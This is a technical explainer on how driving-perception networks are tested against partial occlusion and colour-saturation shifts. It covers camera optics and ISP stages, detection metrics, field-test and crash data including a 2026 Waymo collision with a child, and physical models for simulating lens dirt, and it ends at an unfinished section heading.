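# Testing driving-perception networks against partial occlusion and colour-saturation shifts

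## How a driving camera feeds a network, and what occlusion and saturation change

A driving-perception network is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into output the car can act on, such as boxes around other road users, a label for every pixel, an answer about the scene, or a steering command. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles depend on these networks. Partial occlusion is the loss of part of the camera's view, as when mud or water covers part of the lens or a parked van hides a child. Weather, light or the camera's own processing can also make colours paler or stronger, which is called a shift in colour saturation.

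Engineers test a network against occlusion and colour-saturation shifts by producing them deliberately in stored images, in a simulator or on a real car, then measuring how much worse the network's output or the driving becomes. Occlusion is an obvious condition to test. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* identifies 30 factors that can disturb a car camera's output and describes two as omnipresent, obstruction and distortion by the windscreen. The reason to test colour is less obvious, because the colours in an image depend on the camera as well as on the street.

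### From the street to the network

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on car cameras and defences against them, divides the route from a scene to the software into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. The light in a scene comes from lamps that emit it, surfaces that reflect it and particles in the air that scatter it (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022, *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*). At a junction at dusk, for example, a red traffic light emits light, the red jacket of a pedestrian at the kerb reflects it in all directions, the wet asphalt acts partly as a mirror, and fog or rain blurs the light that passes through.

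Many car cameras sit behind the windscreen, so light passes through the glass first. For decades a windscreen was good enough if a driver could see through it without trouble. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that this standard no longer suffices, and that the glass and the camera form a single, inseparable optical system. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) points out that if the training images came from a roof-mounted camera and the production camera sits behind the windscreen, the network in service receives a kind of image that was missing from its training. The light then reaches the lens, which *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) ranks as the component with the greatest impact on image quality.

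The lens focuses light onto the sensor, a grid of circuits that measure how much light arrives, whatever its colour. A mosaic of filters over the grid lets the sensor record colour. In the common Bayer mosaic, each block of two by two pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. Each pixel therefore records a single colour, and software later estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Automotive sensors often record less colour information in exchange for sensitivity in the dark. An RCCB sensor has clear filters in place of the green ones, and an RCCC sensor keeps only the red filters, with clear ones in place of both green and blue. According to Singh, Singh and Singh (2026), in *The GYYCy Color Filter Array*, high-sensitivity mosaics separate the colours of traffic lights and lane markings less well. Weikl, Schroeder and Stechele (2020), in *Optimization of automotive color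 filter arrays for traffic light color separation*, had already called the common automotive designs unsatisfactory on traffic lights.

What a pixel records also depends on the lamp. Wueller, in *Colors challenges in navigating autonomous vehicles*, makes each channel's value proportional to an integral over wavelength λ:

∫ s(λ) · r(λ) · c(λ) dλ

Here s is the spectrum of the light source, r the share of light that the object reflects at each wavelength, and c the sensitivity of the channel. The jacket determines only r. Changing the light from daylight to a sodium street lamp changes s, and fitting a different filter changes c. The camera can therefore record quite different colours for the same jacket before any software processes the image.

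The sensor then turns the measurements into numbers. How many distinct values it needs depends on its dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record at once. *High-Dynamic-Range Tone Mapping in Intelligent Automotive Systems* (Shopovska, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2023) puts typical commercial automotive cameras at around 70 decibels, or roughly 3,000 to 1. The high-dynamic-range camera used in the study reaches 120 decibels, or a million to 1, and stores 24 bits per value. Most detection networks expect 8 bits, which allow 256 levels per channel, so the range must be compressed.

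That job falls to the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that converts raw sensor data into an ordinary colour picture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) divides its work into two stages. The raw stage repairs defective pixels, sets the black level, evens out the darkening towards the edge of the lens and fills in the missing colours. The second stage works on the full-colour picture and includes the steps that matter most here:

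- White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by gains that it estimates from the image, so that a grey object comes out grey under any lamp. If orange street lighting turns a grey road into (180, 120, 60), gains of two-thirds, 1 and 2 bring it back to (120, 120, 120).
- Colour correction applies a small matrix to each pixel. It undoes the leakage of colour between neighbouring pixels and converts the sensor's response to standard colours. Where it has a lot to correct, it can amplify colour noise as well.
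- Tone mapping compresses the brightness range while trying to keep detail in both the shadows and the highlights.

The order and strength of the steps vary between ISPs. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) also describes a feedback loop in which automatic exposure control uses the current frame to set the sensor's exposure and gain for the next one.

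Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same Scene, Different Pipeline* that engineers typically tune a camera's image signal processor (ISP) for human eyes, even though the same cameras increasingly feed safety-critical detectors. An ISP can have tens to hundreds of adjustable settings, and Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, think it highly unlikely that any two ISPs share a configuration. They expect a network trained on processed images to learn the look of one particular ISP along with the look of a pedestrian. Some researchers therefore tune the ISP for the network instead. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, train a small ISP jointly with the network that will use its output.

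### The networks that receive the image

An object detector finds members of certain classes, such as cars or pedestrians, draws a rectangular bounding box around each, and gives each box a confidence score. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them, while single-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in one pass over the whole image. A pixel-labelling (semantic segmentation) network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement or vehicle.

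A bird's-eye-view network combines images from several cameras around the car into one overhead map of the surroundings. To build that map, it has to infer distances, which a flat image gives only indirectly. A steering network turns an image into a steering command without producing an intermediate description. DAVE-2, which Nvidia introduced in 2016, is the standard small example, and *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) uses it as a test subject. A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question about whether the pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross, and replies in text.

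These differences affect what an error looks like. A detector that misses the pedestrian omits them from its list of detected objects, and later software may or may not add them back using earlier frames or another sensor. A steering network produces no such list, so its error is a wrong steering angle.

### Lens occlusion, object occlusion and test patches

Lens occlusion occurs when something on or near the lens or windscreen, such as mud, water drops, ice or a dead insect, blocks part of the view. Moisture can also condense inside the camera, a problem that *Optical–Structural Optimization for Condensation Suppression in Automotive Camera Modules* tries to prevent through design. The obstruction stays in the same place in the frame while the scene moves behind it, and it usually looks blurred because it is so close to the lens.

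Object occlusion happens in the scene, such as when a van hides the lower half of a pedestrian. Unlike mud on the lens, it can't be fixed by cleaning. The van's edges are as sharp as the rest of the picture, and the hidden area changes from moment to moment as the car, the van and the pedestrian move. A camera on another part of the car may have a clear view of the pedestrian.

Testers imitate occlusion with a patch, which overwrites a region of a stored or simulated image. The simplest version, cutout, uses a plain rectangle. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a software framework for such tests, distinguishes static alterations of single frames, dynamic overlays that stay consistent from frame to frame, and attention-guided alterations, which target the regions that matter most to the network's output. Randomly placed patches show how a network handles chance occlusions, while targeted ones test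 something closer to the worst case. Both differ from an adversarial patch, which is a sticker or image with a pattern that an attacker has computed to fool a network.

Patches and real dirt also enter the pipeline at different points. White balance and exposure control use image statistics, so brown mud across a third of the lens may shift the colour and brightness of the clear part. A tester pastes a rectangular patch onto the picture after the ISP has processed it, so the remaining pixels are unchanged. A patch test can therefore miss some of the harm that dirt does, even if the tester draws the shape carefully.

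### Saturation and clipping

Colour saturation is how far a colour is from grey of the same brightness. Many ISPs have a setting for it. In the open-source ISP that Molloy and colleagues use, a setting of 0 produces a greyscale picture, 256 leaves the colours unchanged and 1,024 makes them four times as saturated.

Clipping is the loss of detail where a pixel reaches its maximum value. It can occur in the sensor, when more light arrives than a pixel can record, or in the ISP, when a contrast or colour step pushes a value past 255 in an 8-bit image. Sensor engineers also call this saturation, and the driving literature uses the word for both clipping and colour intensity. Li and colleagues use "over-saturation" to mean glare from shiny surfaces, and Kühr and colleagues describe blinding attacks as saturating the image sensor.

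A pixel can be saturated in the sensor sense yet have no colour saturation. For example, a patch of sky that clips in all three channels is pure white. When only one channel clips, the hue changes. Suppose a bright red lamp should give (600, 200, 50) on an 8-bit scale. The camera records (255, 200, 50), which is close to amber. Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) describes a real image in which a clipped red channel made red and yellow lights indistinguishable. The company, which makes image-quality test tools, could not tell whether the clipping happened during capture or in later processing. A strong increase in colour saturation may also push a channel to its limit, so the two kinds of saturation can occur together.

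*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) uses "saturation" in yet another sense, for an extreme form of contrast in which a higher "saturation level" pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. A reader who is unsure which kind a paper means can check whether the operation would alter a greyscale photograph, since clipping or added contrast would, but a change of colour saturation would not.

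### Why the changes can hurt

Occlusion removes evidence that a network could use to recognise an object. If the van hides the pedestrian up to the chest, only the head and shoulders remain visible. Whether that is enough depends on which features the network relies on, and these may not be the ones a person would use. Zhang and Zhu build on earlier findings that standard convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters, rely more on local texture than on overall shape. Covering a small but distinctive piece of an object may therefore impair such a network's recognition more than the size of the covered area suggests.

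An obstruction also adds false edges to the image, because brightness changes at its border. Both networks and older algorithms use edges as part of how they describe a scene. If the rim of a drop or the side of a black rectangle runs alongside a lane marking, it could mislead a steering network. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe a related fault in ISPs, where too much sharpening creates duplicate edges beside the real ones.

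A single-stage detector can also use context from the area around a box to classify what the box contains, as Molloy and colleagues note, so hiding the crossing and the kerb may weaken the detection of a pedestrian who is in full view.

Saturation shifts leave every object in place but weaken the cues that depend on colour. Wueller lists driving tasks that need these cues: reading a distant traffic light at night, when its housing is invisible; telling headlights from rear lights; recognising traffic signs; and identifying temporary lane markings, which are yellow in Germany and orange in Austria and overrule the permanent white ones. If the red jacket's pixels are (180, 60, 60) and one of the network's filters responds to red minus green, halving the saturation reduces that difference from 120 to 60, although the jacket's outline is as clear as before.

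A saturation change can also harm a network by making the image unfamiliar. It alters nearly every coloured pixel in the frame at once, including those where colour carries no useful information. If the network has learned the look of one ISP's output, the whole image then falls outside the range of its training, whether the colours are too strong or too weak.

Colour matters for telling a red lamp from an amber one in the same housing, or a yellow line from a white one painted next to it. It may matter less for detecting objects that differ in shape. *ReconfigISP* (2021), which searches automatically for the best processing steps for a given task, produced a visibly discoloured picture for object detection and concludes that colour may matter less there than noise and contrast. That is plausible for the classes it considered, which were people, cars and buses.

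### Intersection over union and average precision

Intersection over union is one of two scores often used to test detectors. It is the area shared by the predicted box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For pixel labels, the same ratio is calculated from the sets of predicted and correct pixels.

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects the detector finds) as the required confidence falls. A box counts as right when its intersection over union passes a threshold. The older PASCAL VOC convention uses a threshold of 50%, while the COCO benchmark averages the result over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

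Suppose a test set contains two pedestrians. The correct box for the first is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but a parked car hides the legs and the detector boxes only the upper 60 rows, so the intersection over union is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.6. The detector reports this box with the highest confidence, then a false alarm, then the second pedestrian with an overlap of 0.8. At an overlap threshold of 50%, precision is 1 when the detector has found half the pedestrians and 0.67 when it has found both, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.83. At a threshold of 75%, the first box no longer counts as a detection, and the average precision of the same output falls to 0.17.

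## How often these conditions occur on the road, and which crashes they are linked to

If a detector loses half its average precision when mud covers a fifth of the lens, whether that matters depends on how often that much mud builds up and what the car does when it happens. Road records answer these questions only partly, because they mostly cover what a warning system or a driver did and seldom what the camera could see.

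### How often a warning system loses its view

In *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) followed 1,958 General Motors (GM) cars of model year 2013 for about a year, with the owners' consent. The University of Michigan ran the study with GM, and GM staff are among the authors. Each car had a forward camera that served both lane-departure warning, which alerts a driver who drifts across a lane line without signalling, and forward collision alert, which warns of closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. The cars came from 48 US states and covered 18.8 million miles in 2.46 million trips and 615,054 hours.

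Counters in each car added up the time each function was ready to warn. When lane-departure warning was not ready, they also recorded why. The denominators differ, partly because each function works only above a minimum speed.

| What the counters recorded | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning ready, median car | about 80% | driving time above 35 mph |
| Collision alert ready, median car | about 90% | driving time above 25 mph with a vehicle detected ahead |
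| Lane-departure warning unavailable, adverse weather | 0.07% | driving time above 45 mph |
| Lane-departure warning unavailable, low visibility | 0.02% | driving time above 45 mph |
| Lane-departure warning unavailable, no valid left lane position | 11.8% | driving time above 45 mph |
| Lane-departure warning unavailable, no valid right lane position | 12.6% | driving time above 45 mph |

In 1,000 hours of driving above 45 mph, the software withdrew the lane warning for about 42 minutes because of adverse weather and 12 minutes because of low visibility. It lacked a valid position for the left line for 118 hours and for the right line for 126 hours. These periods can overlap because the counters logged every reason that applied at each moment.

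The 0.07% figure for weather is a poor estimate of how often something blocks a lens. It would come to only 13 minutes even if it applied to all 314 hours that the average car drove during the study, but none of the system's six codes for being unavailable stood for a blocked lens. Mud that hid one lane line could have been recorded as "invalid lane position", together with worn paint, snow on the road and streets that have no lines. Flannagan and colleagues found that invalid lane positions became rarer as speed rose, which they attributed to the type of road. Road type accounts for some of the 12%, but the counters can't show how much of the rest was due to dirt.

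The counters also depend on the software detecting its own problems. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) gives the global average share of time with precipitation as 11%. American drivers may encounter much less, but even if they drove in rain or snow only 1.1% of the time, the lane warning would have stayed on for more than 90% of that time. The camera may have coped, or the software may have failed to recognise a poor image. The latter seems to have happened in track tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA), where no car warned its driver while water hit the windscreen.

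For collision alert, the study gives similar figures of 0.08% for adverse weather and 0.02% for low visibility. The main text treats them as reliable, but according to an appendix, the collision-alert counters contain errors. The low-speed counter, for instance, should have been close to 100% below 25 mph but was unreasonably small. It is safer to leave these two figures out of any estimate.

The lane-warning figures have other limits. About 62% of the main drivers were 60 or older, and older drivers may put off trips in bad weather. The study recorded numerical data but no video, so nobody could review the camera's view. GM and the university checked the logging in 129 test-track runs, but those runs concentrated on approaching a vehicle ahead, not on bad visibility. The counters also record total time rather than separate episodes, so the same 42 minutes could come from one car in a snowstorm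 or from a few seconds on each of several hundred trips. A tester would want to treat those cases differently.

Availability also varied considerably between cars, particularly for lane-departure warning, so a fleet average can hide a minority of cars that often lose the function. Anyone repeating this work should report the distribution across vehicles and give blocked lenses their own code.

### How water, dirt and ice reach the lens

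A moving car meets more rain than a parked one because it drives into the drops. In *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022) put the intensity of rain striking a car's front at 1.4 times the natural intensity at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. They reproduced three intensities of rain at each of these speeds in a small wind tunnel, where light rain came to 33.5 millimetres an hour at 100 km/h. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 25 millimetres an hour as heavy, so rain that seems light to a person at the roadside can be heavy for an exposed front camera on a motorway.

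The camera in the wind tunnel had a 140° field of view and sat behind a flat acrylic cover. Each condition ran for two minutes, and software divided the frames into 63 boxes and estimated which were in focus. All the boxes were in focus without rain. Most stayed sharp in light rain at 50 km/h, but only small areas did in heavy rain at 100 km/h. Larger drops blurred the image more strongly, while many small drops affected more of it. Pao and colleagues could not say which was worse, since that depends on what the software has to find.

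The test was harsh because the cover had no wiper or water-repellent coating, so drops stayed where many manufacturers would try to remove them. However, the drops arrived at only 25 to 32 km/h, well below the simulated driving speeds, which made the test milder. The experiment also measured focus rather than detection, and a network may still find a car in a blurred image or miss one in a sharp image.

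Wet roads are a second source of water, which is dirtier because tyres lift grit and salt with it. The vehicle ahead throws this spray at the windscreen and front bumper, and the car's own wheels throw it along the doors, where it can reach cameras under the mirrors. Air swirling behind the car carries fine dirt onto the tailgate and reversing camera. This can continue for hours after the rain stops, as long as the road stays wet.

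Dust can collect on a lens even in dry weather. *Evaluation of Camera Recognition Performance under Blockage Using Virtual Test Drive Toolchain* (2023), a Korean paper in the journal *Sensors*, distinguishes three kinds on the country's roads: black dust that contains exhaust, asphalt and tyre particles, yellow dust, and grey dust from cement and stone. The colour of the dirt on a lens therefore depends partly on where the car drives. Insects mostly hit forward-facing surfaces and leave opaque spots that rain alone may not wash off.

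Ice is different because it can build up until it covers the whole opening. *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022), a trade-press feature, quotes Phil Magney of the testing company VSI Labs on this risk. Magney also says that lidar and thermal cameras don't work behind an ordinary windscreen, so the wipers can't keep them clear. Nor do the wipers clear normal cameras mounted on the outside of the car.

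A camera behind the windscreen is therefore the best protected, if the wipers sweep the area in front of it. It still loses some frames because the wiper blade passes through its view. An AAA engineer told Grant that in heavy rain this can be enough to make a car lose track of the lane markings.

A drop also covers more of the view when it is closer to the lens. A drop 1.5 mm across, about the largest average size in the wind tunnel, spans less than 2° on a windscreen 50 mm in front of the lens. On the small cover of an outside camera, 5 mm from the lens, the same drop spans about 17°. One splash can therefore affect much more of an outside camera's picture, although the drop will also look fainter and more blurred.

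Rear and side cameras probably suffer most from road spray, and front bumper cameras from rain and insects. This estimate is based on airflow and geometry; a count of dirty lenses by camera position, per thousand miles and per season, would be better evidence. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Grant that it uses wind tunnels, weather chambers and airflow simulations to predict where rain and snow will collect on its vehicles. It also sent test cars to Seattle, partly for the wet climate, to test hardware that clears water and debris from the sensors.

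### Did a dirty camera cause a Waymo collision in 2019?

The Korean paper says in its introduction that an automated vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a person in January 2019, "with camera pollution found to be the cause". It cites no source for this. If confirmed, the crash would be a strong argument for testing perception networks against dirty lenses.

Two other claims in the same paragraph also have no source. One is that a Tesla Model X crashed in a tunnel in March 2018. The other is that a vehicle from "Intel Zero Waste" hit a person on a pavement in November 2018, supposedly because dust had collected on the vehicle. It is unclear which company that name refers to.

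California is a good place to check because it requires companies testing automated vehicles there to report any collision involving injury, death or property damage within ten days. The California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a list of these reports. It includes one from Waymo for January 2019, dated 26 January, but the entry gives only the company name and date, so it doesn't show whether the car hit a person or what state its cameras were in. The list has no report from Intel for November 2018. Either incident could have happened outside California, though, and Waymo also operated in Phoenix, Arizona.

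The report form has fields for more detail. Waymo (2018), a report on an October 2018 collision, uses the version current at the time, which has one box for a collision between a vehicle and a pedestrian and another for obscured vision. A company representative signs the form under penalty of perjury. The January form should therefore show whether a person was involved. A tick for obscured vision would not prove that a camera was dirty, because a parked lorry can also obscure vision.

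The claim may be true, but it is unverified, so it is not sound evidence that a dirty lens has injured someone. The paper states a finding about the cause, which needs to be supported by an investigation that others can read.

### Pedestrians who step out from behind vehicles

Crash surveys cover far more cases than any one company's reports. The US federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ran a large survey from 2005 to 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) summarises the results for a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes. Investigators gathered information at the scene and worked out what each vehicle was doing beforehand, which event made the crash imminent, and the critical reason for that event. NHTSA says they collected at least 600 data items per crash, on the drivers,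 vehicles, road and surroundings.

Despite its detail, the survey is a weak source on hidden pedestrians because it included only crashes in which at least one light passenger vehicle was damaged badly enough to be towed. A car that hits a child at low speed can usually drive away, so many of the relevant crashes would have been excluded.

Coding crashes by their main cause can also hide the role of obstructions. If a driver pulls out although a van blocks the view, an investigator may reasonably record the driver's bad decision as the main cause. The van is then left out of the table, even though the crash would not have happened without it. A small share for "obstructed view" in such a table would therefore not mean that obstructions are harmless.

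The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a crash in which a vehicle hid a pedestrian from an automated car. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

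The day was clear and dry, so weather played no part. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB account confirms the 17 mph but does not give the impact speed or the moment of detection, so Waymo is the only source for those two details. As of March 2026, investigators had not determined a cause.

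Waymo also argues that its car did better than a person would have. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes its estimate, from a model the company describes as peer-reviewed, that a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a 14 mph impact would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. However, the comparison assumes that the driver would also have been doing 17 mph, and a careful driver might have passed a queue of cars outside a school more slowly. Whether the automated car should have done so is a question about how it chooses its speed, which better detection wouldn't resolve.

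To estimate roughly how much earlier detection would have helped, suppose the car braked at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph would take 3.2 metres, and stopping completely would take 3.6 metres. If braking had begun about 0.06 seconds earlier, or two frames at 30 frames per second, the car would have stopped before reaching the point where it hit her. A test of object occlusion should therefore record how many frames pass between the moment a pedestrian starts to appear and the first detection. Average precision over separate images doesn't measure that delay.

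Camera position also affects the delay. A camera in the front bumper might sit 1.5 metres ahead of one behind the windscreen, so it reaches the same line of sight past a parked vehicle 0.2 seconds sooner at 17 mph. But a bumper camera is exposed to rain and insects, with no wiper to clear them. Moving a camera forward to reduce object occlusion may therefore increase lens occlusion.

Crash data about human drivers apply only partly to cameras. Neither a person nor a camera can see through a large SUV, so human crashes help a tester choose which scenes to build, such as a child emerging from a gap in a queue of cars, but they are a poor guide to how often an automated car would crash there. A person may notice feet under the parked vehicle or a car door opening, but may also be looking at a phone. A camera can't be distracted, but more of the child may have to be visible before the network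 detects one. The Waymo case is also limited as evidence about cameras, since the company's cars carry lidar too.

### Rain, snow and glare

Statistics on weather and crashes are easier to find than statistics on hidden pedestrians, but they are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite a 70% higher accident risk in rain, and more than 30,000 US crashes a year on snowy or icy roads or during snowfall or sleet. Pao and colleagues attribute half of all weather-related crashes to rain. These figures come from traffic in which people do nearly all the driving. They also combine the effects of poor visibility and of roads on which it is harder to stop, and a camera that saw perfectly would remove only the first.

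The GM field test allows the driver's response to be examined separately, because it recorded how long drivers took to brake after a collision alert and whether the wipers were on. With the wipers running, drivers braked 0.07 seconds later on average. When the vehicle ahead was slowing or had stopped, the difference was 0.11 seconds, or about 3 metres at 60 mph. Tyre grip can't affect how soon a driver reaches the pedal, so Flannagan and colleagues plausibly link the delay to poorer visibility. The effect is small, and drivers who braked later also braked slightly harder. It was also measured in people, who had to look up, see the danger and react. The equivalent for a camera would be extra frames before the first confident detection, which a tester has to measure directly.

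It is more doubtful that results about glare carry over from drivers to cameras. Light from a low sun scatters inside a driver's eye, whereas in a camera it clips part of the image and can reflect between the glass surfaces of the lens. A driver can lower a visor, while a high-dynamic-range sensor may keep detail that the driver loses. The two may therefore fail in different places on the same road, although dirt on the windscreen worsens glare for both by spreading sunlight over the whole view.

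Crash records could help in studying sun glare if they included the right variables. The GM study recorded the sun's elevation but used it as a measure of how dark it was. A study of glare would also need the sun's compass direction and the car's heading, because a low sun behind the car does little harm to a forward camera. Regulators take the risk seriously. The US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system concerns crashes in poor visibility, including sun glare.

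Automated vehicles provide limited data on these conditions because for years their operators kept them away from them. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues wrote that such vehicles barely operated in heavy rain or snow. The University of Michigan stopped its automated shuttle whenever the wipers had to run continuously, and GM prohibited the use of Super Cruise in rain, fog, ice and snow. A clean safety record from a service that stops in bad weather therefore shows little about how safe it would have been if it had kept running. Anyone who uses newer fleet data should check when the operator suspends service and count only the miles driven in the condition of interest.

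### Why the records can't show the effect of colour

Fog, tunnels and dusk all change colour saturation. Fog adds whitish light to every pixel. If fog at (200, 200, 200) replaces half the light from a red jacket at (180, 60, 60), the camera records (190, 130, 130). The difference between red and green drops from 120 to 60, as it does when a tester halves the saturation. Some older tunnel and street lamps emit almost only yellow light, so the jacket and a green coat appear as lighter and darker versions of one hue. At dusk the sensor collects less light, and many image signal processors then reduce saturation because strong colour makes the noise more visible.

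Each of these conditions changes more than saturation. Fog also lowers contrast, and dusk adds noise and motion blur. So even a reliable count of crashes in fog would not show how many happened because colours were pale.

The GM counters had no entry for colour. Investigators can photograph the jacket and the lamps after a crash, but not the image that a network received just before impact. So neither the field test nor the crash survey can be used to link a saturation shift to a crash or to estimate how often large shifts occur. Colour is therefore a weaker candidate for testing than occlusion if the test budget is allocated according to known crashes. The argument for testing it has to come from tasks that depend on colour, such as reading a distant traffic light at night.

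Measuring the exposure would not be difficult. A car could calculate the average saturation of each frame and add it to a histogram, much as the GM cars did with speed, and record the time of day and whether the wipers and headlights were on. It would also have to record its image signal processor's settings, because a software update can suddenly change saturation across a whole fleet, even in clear weather.

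## Simulating a partly blocked view

Dirty lenses are too rare for testers to wait for them. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) describe putting a random pattern of dirt on the lens of a wide-angle parking camera, having drivers take the car out for a while, and then repeating the process. This could not cover every kind of road, and it produced no clean version of the same images for comparison. Most testers therefore start from clean recordings and add the obstruction in software.

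Most of the software methods are versions of one formula, which mixes the clean image I with a picture of the dirt, D:

I' = (1 − M)·I + M·D

M is the opacity of the mask at each pixel, from 0 for clear to 1 for opaque, and D is the colour of the dirt. If a pedestrian's red jacket is (180, 60, 60) and the dirt is a brown (90, 70, 50), an opacity of 0.4 changes the jacket's colour to (144, 64, 56). The methods differ in where they get M and D.

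### Black rectangles

Cutout, which is also used to train networks, sets M to 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and uses plain black or grey as D. The tester chooses the rectangle's size, position and colour. The method needs almost no computation, and anyone can repeat the test exactly.

*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) sets the severity of occlusion by the share of the image that the mask covers, from 5% to 60%. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, 5% is a square about 215 pixels wide. Coverage alone doesn't fully describe a test, because one such square can hide a whole pedestrian, while 500 scattered squares about 10 pixels wide cover the same area and may hide nobody completely.

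*DeepXplore* (2017) is a tool that searches for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. It was tested on networks that included three steering networks based on Nvidia's DAVE design. In one mode, the search can change only a single small rectangle, which represents an attacker blocking part of the camera. In another, it can only darken many tiny squares, which represent dirt on the lens. The search uses the networks' gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output, so its patches are closer to a worst case than to random spatter. In a separate mode that only makes the whole image lighter or darker, it produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per steering network from 2,000 starting images, but these counts are not evidence about the effect of dirt.

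### The shadow of a speck on the windscreen

A black rectangle has sharp edges and lets no light through. Whether dirt on the windscreen looks like that depends on its size compared with the lens opening. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening is 3 mm wide and the windscreen is 50 mm in front of it. Light from a distant point arrives as nearly parallel rays, so the beam that ends in one pixel is also about 3 mm wide where it crosses the glass. A speck that covers part of the beam's cross-section blocks the same share of its light.

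A round speck 2 mm across can cover at most (2/3)², or 44%, of a beam. It dims every beam whose centre passes within 2.5 mm of its own centre, which at 50 mm corresponds to 2.9° on either side. The speck therefore casts a soft shadow about 5.7° wide, and the darkest part keeps 56% of the light.

A splash 10 mm across is wider than the beam and can block it completely. For a speck of width s, an opening of width A and a distance d, the angles are:

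- whole shadow: 2 · arctan((s + A) / 2d)
- fully dark core, if s is larger than A: 2 · arctan((s − A) / 2d)

The 10 mm splash therefore leaves a fully dark core of about 8° inside a shadow of about 15°.

Suppose the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60°, or 32 pixels per degree. A tester who ignores the lens opening would draw the 2 mm speck as a black disc 2.3° wide, or 73 pixels. This disc would hide most of an adult standing 40 metres away. Behind the real speck, the adult would look darker but keep a sharp outline. The disc removes the same total amount of light as the speck but concentrates the loss on fewer pixels. Its edge is also only one pixel wide, whereas the real shadow fades over about 73 pixels.

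Small, hard-edged patches imitate windscreen dirt poorly because they destroy detail that the dirt would only dim and add edges that the dirt would not produce. A black patch imitates the large splash better, as long as the tester softens its border over about 110 pixels.

On an outside camera's cover, 5 mm from the opening, the 2 mm speck still blocks at most 44% of the light, but it does so across roughly 50° of the view. Eigen (2013), in *Restoring an Image*, notes that the camera must be right up against the glass for dirt to blur until it is invisible. Dirt on a windscreen a few centimetres in front of the camera would therefore remain visible.

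NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) is based on the rule about the covered share of the beam. It adds up the losses from the particles that affect a pixel and multiplies the pixel's brightness by the fraction of light that remains. The resulting images resembled photographs of a white target taken through a dusty lens at three aperture settings. The model assumes each particle is smaller than the beam, so it fits the 2 mm speck but not the 10 mm splash. It also leaves out the light that dust scatters into the camera.

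Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, include that light. In their model, the camera records

I' = I·a + c·b

where a is the share of light that gets through at each pixel, b is the pattern of scattering, and c is the total light that reaches the lens from its surroundings. Both a and b are blurred because the dirt is out of focus, but the scene itself stays sharp. The team projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene to separate the two terms, and the result matched the model with an average error of 0.6%.

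In the general blend, M corresponds to 1 − a and M·D to c·b. The dirt therefore has no fixed colour and should brighten when the car leaves a tunnel, which a mask with a constant brown D does not reproduce. The simplified model fails when the surrounding light is extremely uneven, as with a low sun, so even a careful mask may produce less glare than a real dirty windscreen.

These formulas apply to amounts of light, but stored images contain values that the image signal processor (ISP) has already adjusted. If the ISP used a common brightness curve (a gamma of 2.2), losing 44% of the light would reduce a pixel from 200 to about 153. Blending the stored image with black at 0.44 opacity gives 112, which is much too dark. It is better to convert the image back to approximate light levels, blend it with black, and then reapply the curve.

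### Blurred ellipses

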